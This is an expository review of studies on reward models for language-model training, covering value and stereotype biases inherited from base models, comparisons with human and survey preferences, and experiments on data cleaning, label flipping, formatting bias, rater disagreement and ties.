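*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", along with words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model gave "freedom" its highest score and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words about violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama-based one.

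To compare the models with people, the team used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. Each reward model ranked the same items, more than 7,000 in all. The team measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, two rankings order a random pair of items the same way with probability (1 + τ)/2, which is about 78% for two models and about 65% for a model and the visitors.

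Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but a sixth ranked "Sports bra" first. The human data came from volunteers who visited a website and also saw pictures, so the gap between models and people is a rough measure at best, though the disagreement between models doesn't depend on who used the site.

### Question framing and groups of people

Christian and colleagues also compared how reward models scored tokens as answers to questions about the best and the worst thing ever. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The two rankings were therefore not roughly the reverse of each other, as they would be if the models treated "worst" as the opposite of "best". Scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones on the "best" question. The average pattern reversed on the "worst" question, but only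 five of the ten models showed the reversal individually.

Developers usually ask raters which answer is better, never which is worse. The researchers suspect that this leaves reward models less sensitive to differences between harmful answers, but they did not test the idea. A team could test it by asking half its raters which answer is better and the other half which is worse.

Some models gave very low scores to words for groups of people. In the Llama-based model described above, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the whole vocabulary. Visitors to EloEverything ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The team attributes this to such words appearing mostly in rejected answers, such as hateful ones, so that training against harmful text also lowers the score of the word itself. A search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens supports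 this explanation. "Jews" turned up for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, which suggests that the model penalises any mention of the group.

### Do one-word answers represent longer ones?

Reward models normally score whole answers, so patterns in single words may not hold for longer text. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this limit and partly address it with a search on one of the ten models. Since nobody can score every possible sentence, they used an algorithm that can start from any string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. As with single tokens, strings of code scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, while answers stressing that the question is subjective scored well on both.

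The reply shows that some patterns extend beyond one word, but most of the strings were ungrammatical and unlike anything a policy would write. The researchers did not repeat their framing tests or the comparison with people on longer answers. Audits that use ordinary sentences are better evidence on this point.

### How much the base model accounts for

Christian and colleagues (2026) also examined why some models ranked tokens more alike than others. For each pair of models, they recorded whether the two shared a base model and a developer, and how close they were in size and leaderboard position. The base model alone accounted for just over a quarter of the variation in how differently the models ranked tokens (R² = 0.27).

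That figure is an association. When the 2025 analysis included both the base model and leaderboard position, R² rose to 0.80, and position had a much larger coefficient (0.69, against 0.05 for the base model). But ten models are too few to separate the two factors, which overlap heavily in this sample. The three highest-placed models were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, and all six Llama models ranked between 10th and 20th.

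### Which features raise the score

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many points each feature of an answer adds to its score, whereas a token search produces a list that somebody has to interpret. The study used Anthropic's 160,800 helpful-harmless pairs and two small reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The models had the same architecture, but OpenAssistant trained the first on three other datasets and the second on those plus Anthropic's.

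GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. Two were the intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive sentiment. The team then fitted

score = α + Σ β_f × (1 if the text has feature f, otherwise 0) + error

with a separate α for each pair, so that the comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The coefficient β_f is the feature imprint. For harmlessness it was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second, on a scale where the second model's scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Since the main known difference between the two models is one dataset, this comes closer than most audits to measuring the effect of a single decision.

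Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected answer higher. It was 43% for the first model and 26% for the second. In 8% of pairs, the first model scored the preferred answer higher but the second did not. Many of the labels are doubtful, so these mismatches are not necessarily faults in the model, although the term suggests they are. Anthropic's raters often disagreed with its researchers, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it did find a difference, it matched the human label in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also matched it, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. Either the labels in that second group are often mistaken, or the language models share a reading of "helpful" and "harmless" that differs from the raters'.

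To measure alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a clear effect. When the chosen answer became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new mismatch with the human choice rose by 12 to 13%. These effects are small, and the team warns that some feature labels change when a different language model assigns them.

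### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whose opinions reward models reflect. Seven public models scored every answer option for 493 questions from Pew surveys. Elle converted each question's scores into percentages, by dividing e^score for each option by the sum over all options, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For N ordered options, the fit is

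1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps respondents would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A fit of 1 is perfect.

Overall fit with people depended mainly on the reward model. In a similar test on PRISM, fit with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the ranking of groups by fit was broadly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. The models fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and fitted people at the political extremes among the worst.

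A model can score well on this measure without distinguishing between the options. Suppose 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% of people choose the four options of a question. A model that gives all four the same score has a fit of 0.90, while a model that puts all its weight on the most popular option has a fit of 0.77. A model with nearly equal scores also best fits the groups whose answers are most evenly spread. This might explain part of the gap between models, and why the same groups rank highest. One could check this by computing each group's fit with a model that scores every option equally.

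*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing pairs of full-length answers. GPT-4o answered questions from PRISM twice, taking opposite sides on an item from the World Values Survey, and rewrote each answer in 16 styles. Two trained reward models and four general language models then chose between the answers in each pair.

With no information about the user, all six reward models favoured answers that gave little importance to God, national pride or respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether people can be trusted, so a developer's choice of reward model matters more on those subjects. The benchmark has only 24 conversations, and Ghate and colleagues note that answers from another writer might have given different results.

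An earlier paper, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), reports that three public reward models all scored left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones. Reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones did the same in 11 of 12 cases, so the lean need not come from raters' political preferences. These results are in some tension with Elle's finding about the American South, possibly because of the effect of nearly equal scores.

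### Averages that hide opposite preferences

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) audited 27 models. Some were policies whose probabilities can serve as scores. One test offers two sensible continuations of a sentence, one that matches a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The table gives the results for a popular Llama-based model from Skywork, with log-odds converted to percentages.

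| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotypical continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because the preferences cancel out. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the audit, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite.

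A second test swaps "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences about people's jobs. One model, ArmoRM, showed almost no preference in this test, but chose the gender stereotype about two thirds of the time in the first. Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat this as a disagreement between two measures of the same bias. But the tests arguably estimate different quantities, since a model that scores "he" higher for half the jobs and "she" higher for the other half would look neutral in the second test no matter how stereotypical its choices were.

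Auditors also make choices that can change their results, such as how to word a prompt. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text raised one model's share of stereotypical choices from 41% to 55%. In a test of everyday moral judgment, a clearer instruction raised a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 39% to nearly 100%. The results of an audit that uses a single wording may therefore be specific to that wording.

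### Why benchmark accuracy doesn't settle the matter

Among the 24 models with RewardBench results, those with higher benchmark scores tended to be more accurate on safety and ethics questions (a rank correlation of 0.80) and to show less racial stereotyping (0.56), but not less gender stereotyping. The correlation with racial stereotyping disappeared among models from the same base-model family.

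Accuracy is a poor measure of a reward model's values. Two models that each match 90% of held-out labels can disagree on up to 20% of the pairs, if they never err on the same pair. In a test of 1,000 pairs, 50 might concern a contested question that splits raters evenly. Two models could give opposite answers on all 50 and still match about 25 of those labels each, so their overall accuracy could be the same.

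Researchers call it model multiplicity when many models perform equally well on a chosen measure but differ in their individual predictions or other properties. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term procedural multiplicity for different choices along the model-building pipeline. These choices, which include analyst degrees of freedom, can produce such models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) points out that conflicting predictions are not always bad. But they mean that a developer who picks a reward model by accuracy alone leaves its other properties to chance.

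In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed how far reward models can diverge even when trained on the same preference data. They pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, which changed both its initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times, again with different seeds. At the largest of three model sizes, the 25 reward models for helpfulness averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

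Some of that disagreement is harmless, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers clearly lower than the model that chose them did. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a similar result for ten reward models that shared most of their training. The gaps between their scores varied from answer to answer, so the scores differed by more than a constant.

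### Why audits can't isolate one decision

Developers rarely release several training runs of the same reward model, so auditors usually can't tell how much of a difference between two models is due to chance. Released models also tend to differ in data, filters, loss and base model all at once, often with poor documentation, so nobody can attribute a difference to any one of these choices. Agreement between models is also hard to interpret when their training data are related. One of the models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined in detail was trained on data derived from Skywork's, so a bias that the two share may count as only one piece of evidence.

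The models that favoured "love" and "freedom" allow a nearly fair comparison because they share a developer and preference data. But they are only one pair, and their base models differ in size as well as origin. Christian and colleagues tested the base model's effect directly in 2026 by training their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings, and the difference remained.

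## Training experiments that change the data

Researchers can test how a decision about data affects a model by preparing the same raw pairs in two ways, training a model on each version with the same base model, loss and settings, and comparing the results. Few of the studies below report runs with several random seeds, so chance may explain some of the differences.

Most of these experiments measure accuracy or general quality, such as how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred, or how highly a judge rates a trained policy's answers. To measure values, researchers have to test which kind of answer a model favours when people could reasonably choose either, such as a formatted answer or a plain one.

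Several of the studies also skip the reward model and train a policy on the preference pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their results show how a data decision affects a policy, and are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Thirteen ways to clean the same data

*Secrets of RLHF II* (2024) trained reward models on a preference dataset and then used them to check its labels. For a significant share of pairs, the models scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, which might mean that a rater had made a mistake. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of finding and treating suspect data, including this one, on four datasets.

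Eight of the methods look for wrong labels. They use four rules, each in one version that deletes the suspect pairs and another that flips their labels. The first rule treats a label as suspect if GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The second follows *Secrets of RLHF II*. It averages the scores of eight reward models trained on the dataset, and treats the pairs where the chosen answer leads by least, or trails, as suspect. The last two rules use six public reward models. One treats a label as suspect if a majority of the models score the rejected answer higher, and the other only if all six do.

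Of the remaining five, two keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for having many topic tags or varied ones, and three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answers. None of the five measures which answer is better.

For each cleaned dataset, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen answers and then applied DPO to the pairs. A separate reward model scored the resulting policy's answers. For 200 prompts, GPT-4o also compared the policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the uncleaned data, and Yeh and Li reported the share of wins and ties.

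| Dataset | Training pairs | Methods with a higher average score than no cleaning | Best by average score | Best by share of wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 160,800 | 8 of 13 | Committee majority, delete | Most topic tags (76%) |
| UltraFeedback | 54,825 | 3 of 13 | Committee majority, delete | Two methods level (69%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 72,996 | 6 of 13 | Committee majority, delete | Most topic tags (78%) |
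| HelpSteer2 | 8,677 | 5 of 13 | Committee majority, delete | Committee majority, delete (75%) |

Cleaning raised the average score in only 22 of 52 cases. Of the methods, deleting the pairs that most of the committee disagreed with gave the highest average score on every dataset, but the highest share of wins and ties on only one dataset.

The share of wins and ties is a generous measure, because two identical policies would each exceed 50% if the judge declared any ties. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods exceeded 50%, although ten lowered the average score. With 200 prompts, a share near 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so many of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

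The average score depends on which reward model does the scoring. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two others, and the committee rule still came first in most cases. But one of the two gave its highest score for UltraFeedback to the policy trained on uncleaned data. The evaluators may also tend to score responses the way the committee does. One evaluator comes from the developer of a committee member, and Yeh and Li chose the committee from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on that leaderboard shared a base model or had very similar training data.

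Yeh and Li report no repeated runs, but some of their results suggest how large chance effects may be. When they used one of the prediction-based rules to delete 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of PKU-SafeRLHF, the average scores were 7.11, 6.32, 6.93 and 6.72. If the amount deleted caused these differences, the scores would probably change more smoothly. For rules that need a percentage, they reported whichever of the four worked best, which gave those rules an advantage.

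### Do the rankings hold elsewhere?

Yeh and Li compared their two leading methods, committee majority with deletion and choosing the prompts with the most topic tags, using eight training algorithms, for a total of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The committee method had the higher average score in 20 combinations and the topic-tag method in 12. Measured by share of wins and ties, each method did better in 16.

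The committee rule produced a higher average score than no cleaning in 30 of the 32 combinations. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31, on HelpSteer2 with an algorithm called CPO.

They also tested both methods on five base models and four datasets, using DPO throughout. The committee rule beat no cleaning in 15 of the 20 combinations, and the topic-tag rule did so in 10. The committee rule helped every base model on the Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF data, but it failed to help in five of the ten combinations that used UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. A developer who had tested it only on the first two datasets would have overestimated how well it works on the others.

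The benchmark doesn't include a baseline that deletes pairs at random, which would show how much of each effect comes from having less data. This matters because the methods delete very different amounts. Keeping 6,000 prompts discards about 96% of Anthropic's training data but only about 31% of HelpSteer2.

### Deleting a suspect pair or flipping its label

What analysts do with suspect pairs can matter more than the rule they use to find them. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the policy trained on uncleaned data scored 6.32 on average. Deleting the pairs on which the committee majority disagreed with the label raised the score to 8.48, while flipping the labels of those pairs lowered it to 3.18. Deletion also did better than flipping on the other three datasets, but by smaller margins.

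Yeh and Li read 100 pairs from HelpSteer2, 50 that the committee had marked as suspect and 50 that it had not. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is clearly better, so flipping the label does not fix the problem. Some of the suspect labels were correct, and flipping made them wrong.

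Flipping labels can work if the rule for finding errors is accurate enough. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, nearly all with prompts or answers written by language models. The first stage had eight rounds, in which annotators checked some pairs under a strict protocol and language models labelled others using the checked pairs as examples. In the second stage, a "gold" reward model trained only on human-checked pairs helped sort the rest. The team kept a pair if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model so far. They set the other pairs aside and tried flipping their labels.

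The team then asked people to judge samples of the kept and flipped pairs.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older public models, combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

With the older models, flipping 100 labels would correct 60 and make 40 correct labels wrong. Deleting the pairs would remove all 100 from training, so it is probably safer. With the team's own filter, flipping would correct 92 labels and make 8 wrong. This difference may explain why flipping did badly in the cleaning benchmark, which relied on older public models, although the two projects used different data.

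The first-stage results fit that explanation. The table gives average scores on reward-model benchmarks after the eighth round, when the score for uncurated data was 72.2.

| Who guided the filter | Suspect pairs left out | Suspect pairs flipped and added |
|---|---|---|
| Human-checked examples and language models | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Language models and the best reward model only | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Flipping added 4.0 points with human guidance and 0.3 without it. An experiment that varied only flipping or only human guidance would not have shown this interaction.

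Liu and colleagues also roughly estimate how much scores vary by chance. They trained a reward model on each of three comparable subsets of the data, and the final scores differed by up to 0.6 points. Relabeling by annotators who saw only the conversation therefore made no clear difference (0.4 points). Adding written guidance on what to look for in each pair raised the score by 1.1 points, and the full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants, raised it by 3.2.

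These scores all measure accuracy on benchmarks. The protocol could well have changed values too, because it specified which qualities annotators should reward in each pair, put uncontroversial pairs first and discarded pairs an annotator couldn't decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not fully capture minority preferences. They also mention an early experiment in which mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues such as text format, which they consider under-studied.

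### How a few hundred pairs can create a preference

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured whether their reward models preferred formatted answers. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and removed every example that contained bold text or lists. Then they added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as preferred. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each mixture and tested it on 200 more such pairs for each format. A reward model with no preference for formatting would choose the formatted answer 50% of the time.

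| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The bold and list figures come from separate training runs. Even 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs. So few pairs can have a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the model can reduce its loss on them only by rewarding the format. Ordinary pairs differ in content, length and wording, so the model learns much less from each one about any single feature. In these experiments, the rest of the data also contained no formatted answers that could have countered the effect.

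The smaller differences in the table mean little. With 200 test pairs, a result of 57.5% is barely distinguishable from 50%. Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence that removing formatted examples leaves a bias, but in a later experiment with what seems to be the same treatment, the result for bold text was 49.0%.

That later experiment shows more clearly what filtering achieves. A reward model trained on unfiltered data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Deleting every pair with either format removed the preference, bringing these figures to 49.0% and 52.5%. But it also removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy fell in all four categories of RewardBench, including from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. The team did not compare this with deleting 57% of pairs at random, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the smaller dataset and how much from losing formatted answers.

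An alternative kept all the data and trained the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for format. An extra term in the loss penalised correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The quality score alone favoured bold text 50.5% of the time and lists 53.0% of the time, with almost no loss of accuracy.

A team that removes the preference for lists is also making a decision about values, because it is deciding that the preference shouldn't count. In votes from Chatbot Arena, lists appear in 39% of the answers people preferred and 32% of those they rejected. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the answers, but some people probably find lists easier to read.

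Training a policy can amplify such preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained policies against a reward model that favoured bold text and lists. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training made the policy use these formats more than DPO on a fixed set of answers did. After one round with 20,000 prompts, a policy trained with one of these methods was about as biased as one trained by ordinary DPO on 60,000.

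### Filters that have preferences of their own

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used FsfairX, a public reward model, to check the labels in five DPO datasets. In four of them, FsfairX scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. They then built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets, keeping pairs that had good prompts and in which FsfairX also scored the chosen answer higher.

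The filter also changed the subject matter. Information-seeking prompts make up 48.6% of TuluDPO, the largest of the five datasets, but only 28.5% of the first version of UltraMix. The team puts TuluDPO's share at 38% elsewhere, which would make the drop about half as large. The first version did better than TuluDPO on average but worse on instruction following and coding, so the team added back about 20,000 pairs chosen by task.

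The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. It raised the average score on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following from 53.96 to 56.04 for a Llama policy and from 59.56 to 62.05 for a Qwen policy. It also did better than TuluDPO on six other models. An improvement on all eight models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the team had adjusted the mixture after seeing results on the same benchmarks.

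None of the benchmarks measures preferences, and FsfairX strongly favors bold text. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs that differed only in formatting, it scored the answer with bold text higher 95.5% of the time. Keeping only the pairs where its ranking matches the human label will therefore tend to keep those in which people preferred bold text and drop those in which they preferred the plain answer. ArmoRM, one of the six models on Yeh and Li's committee, scored bold text higher 98% of the time. Djuhera and colleagues checked that a second reward model gave similar results overall, but two reward models can have the same bias. Neither team tested whether its filter made the trained policies use more formatting.

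### Training on majority labels or on every judgment

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared training on majority labels with training on every judgment. They used MultiPref and about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, for which they obtained the individual ratings. By their definition, which leaves out mild disagreements, raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

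Most of this disagreement had causes other than error. The team read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Differences in answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear prompts in 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed, contributed in 14% and 24%.

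The team trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the Bradley-Terry loss and tested them on about 500 pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability that a reward model assigned to whichever answer it favoured.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every judgment | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
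| Raters disagree | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Raters disagree strongly | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |

Training on every judgment lowered the reward models' confidence on all kinds of pairs. Neither version was clearly less confident when raters disagreed.

Part of the reason is how the team measured confidence. The probability for the favoured answer can never be below 50%, so even random scores would appear to favour one answer. More importantly, the reward model's input is only the text, not how raters split on the test pair, so its scores depend on features it learned to reward in other pairs. Contested pairs often differ in obvious ways, such as length. If most raters in the training data preferred long answers, the reward model gives the longer answer a much higher score, even when people are divided about that pair.

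A single score also cannot show that an answer is divisive. An answer that half the raters love and half dislike can get the same score as one that everybody finds acceptable. Disagreement can appear only as a small gap between two answers' scores, but two answers that everyone considers equally good also have a small gap.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard reward models favour one side of contested questions. That conclusion fits the majority-label versions better than the others. When four raters split three to one, 75% favour one answer, so a prediction of 66% on contested pairs is not especially decisive. The 67% prediction on pairs where the raters agreed is more surprising, because a reward model that could detect agreement would predict a much higher figure.

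On MultiPref, the aggregation rule hardly changed the reward model's accuracy, but training on majority labels made the model overconfident. The version trained on every judgment matched 64.8% of individual judgments and had an average confidence of 64.7%. The version trained on majority labels matched 66.3% but had an average confidence of 76.2%. This overconfidence would affect a policy trained on the model's scores, because 76.2% confidence corresponds to a score gap of 1.16 and 64.7% to a gap of 0.61.

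This experiment could not produce reversals like the one in the ten-rater example because it included no search for cases where the two rules favour different answers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models that predict an average and a spread for each answer, so that a divisive answer can have a wide spread. They measured how well each reward model could tell a contested pair from an agreed one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the ordinary reward models scored 0.46 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, and the new kind scored 0.62. It matched 66.4% of judgments, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement is modest, but it suggests the text contains some clues about what will divide people, and that ordinary reward models can't represent them.

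### Adjusting for individual raters

Raters use scales differently. One person's 70 may be another's 50, and some people spread their scores more widely than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for this after training, without changing the reward model. For each rater j, the method predicts

rating = αⱼ × r + βⱼ

where r is the reward model's score, αⱼ reflects how widely the rater spreads ratings, and βⱼ how high they are in general. Estimates from a handful of ratings are unreliable, so the method moves each one towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight

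ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² measures how much raters truly differ and V how uncertain the estimate is. For example, if V is three times τ², the weight is 0.25. A rater who seems to score 20 points higher than average then gets an adjustment of 5 points.

Raj tested this on PRISM. The reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on about 21,500 preference pairs, and the adjustments covered 1,394 participants. The typical error in predicting a person's rating on the 100-point scale fell from 25.5 points to 23.3 (8.6%). The error was 23.7 points when using each rater's own estimates without moving them towards the average. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the error fell by 9.7%.

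Much of this gain comes from knowing who gives high scores in general. Some of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores to remove their information about the answers, and the part that depended on real scores was smaller. Demographic groups would have been a poor substitute for individual adjustments. Of six characteristics, only gender was clearly related to the adjustments, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people score.

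The method barely changes how answers are ranked. Multiplying all scores by a positive number and adding a constant keeps them in the same order, and Raj found an accuracy of 68.3% on pairs both with and without the individual adjustments. If a pooled reward model ranks B above A, the adjusted scores will do the same for every rater with a positive αⱼ, including those who prefer A. An analyst has to weight the raters during training to change which answer ranks first.

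Skywork's keep-or-flip procedure is in effect an extreme form of such weighting, although Liu and colleagues don't describe it that way. Fewer than 20 annotators did the human checking. Liu and colleagues trained the gold model on these annotators' judgments, then used it to help decide which of tens of millions of other labels to keep. The benchmark results suggest that the annotators were careful, but a different group might have produced an equally accurate reward model with different values.

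When Raj trained reward models to predict how coherent answers were, the adjustments made predictions worse on two of three Llama-type base models. They helped on the same base models when the reward models were trained to predict how wordy answers were. Raj had registered the coherence test in advance, so the failures are more informative than if they had turned up in a search through many settings.

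### Training on ties

Chen and colleagues built the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas into DPO and tested them on machine translation and summarisation. Adding tied pairs to the data lowered performance with ordinary DPO, which has to treat one answer as the winner, but not with either of the two formulas. In all three cases, adding ties kept the policy closer to the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the penalty for drift.

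The loss explains why. In DPO, the score of an answer y is

β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

so it measures how much more likely the trained policy is to write the answer than the starting model was. Both formulas make a tie most probable when two answers have equal scores. For answers A and B, equal scores mean

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = π₀(A|x) / π₀(B|x)

A tied pair therefore pulls the policy towards the starting model's balance between the two answers. Ordinary DPO has a similar tendency when the winners of tied pairs are arbitrary, because opposing labels largely cancel out over many similar pairs. But each arbitrary label also teaches the model a distinction that isn't there, which may be why performance suffered.

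Dropping ties removes this restraint, so the resulting policy moves further from the starting model. Someone comparing it with a policy trained on all the data could mistake the extra drift for a stronger human preference. A fair comparison would adjust β so that both policies drift equally far.

### Accuracy and values

The table sets out what the studies with published comparisons of data treatments measured. "Spread across seeds" refers to their main results.

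| Study | Data | Models trained | Outcome | Spread across seeds | Two choices varied together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Li | Four datasets, 8,677 to 160,800 pairs | Llama3-8B and four others | Quality of answers | None | Cleaning with algorithm, and with base model |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 million pairs | Eight reward models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | Accuracy | None | Flipping with human guidance |
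| Zhang and colleagues, on formatting | 71,600 pairs before filtering | Llama-3-8B | Values (formatting) and accuracy | None | Biased data with algorithm, in part |
| Djuhera and colleagues | Five datasets and three mixtures | Eight policies, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Accuracy | None | Dataset with model |
| Zhang and colleagues, on disagreement | About 10,000 and 12,000 pairs | Llama-3-8B | Accuracy and confidence | None | Labels with loss, on one dataset |
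| Raj | About 21,500 pairs | Qwen2.5-7B and others | Error in predicted ratings | Five seeds in one extra test | Rated quality with base model |

Only the formatting study measured which kind of answer a reward model favours, and formatting is a minor value compared with one such as respect for authority. The disagreement study measured how strongly reward models favoured one side, but not which side they favoured.

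A cleaning rule could shift more serious values without changing accuracy. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs comparing a religious answer with a secular one, and raters chose the secular answer in 600 of them. The predictions of a secular-leaning committee of reward models match 90% of the secular labels and 60% of the religious ones. If the analyst deletes the pairs whose labels don't match the committee's predictions, 540 secular choices and 240 religious ones remain. The secular share rises from 60% to 69%, and the score gap that a Bradley-Terry model learns doubles from 0.41 to 0.81. Flipping those labels instead would raise the share to 70%.

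On new pairs judged by the same raters, the reward models trained on the original and cleaned data would both pick the secular answer every time, and both would be right 60% of the time. A benchmark that counts correct choices would score them equally. A policy trained with the second model would still favour secular answers more strongly, because that model's score gap is larger.

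## Training experiments that change the model

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can still differ, because the base model, the loss and the random seed also affect the result. Experiments on the base model have measured learned values directly, while most work on the loss and the seed has measured accuracy.

### Word lists for agency and communion

One developer's Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to "love", while the same developer's Llama-based model gave its highest scores to "freedom". In 2026 Christian and colleagues used word lists from psychology to test whether this difference was part of a wider pattern. Their main list, the Big Two dictionary, contains agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills", "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

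The team used the ten released reward models from the earlier token search to score nouns from the list as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked, in various wordings, for the best thing in the world, and half asked for the worst. On the "best" questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the "worst" questions, as expected if the scores reflect a preference.

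The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which psychologists call a medium effect. If the ranks in both groups followed normal distributions, a random rank from the group that favours a kind of word would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models favoured agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens included on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models.

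A second list, of words about moral concerns, gave less consistent results. On the "best" questions, Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care reversed on the "worst" questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of question, so those scores are hard to interpret as values.

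### The reward implied by two language models

The difference appears before any reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 nouns that are in both models' vocabularies, and found the same split between agency and communion. They also found it in the pretrained versions, before instruction tuning.

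The team also expressed the difference between the two language models as a reward. When developers train a policy on a reward r with a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the starting model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

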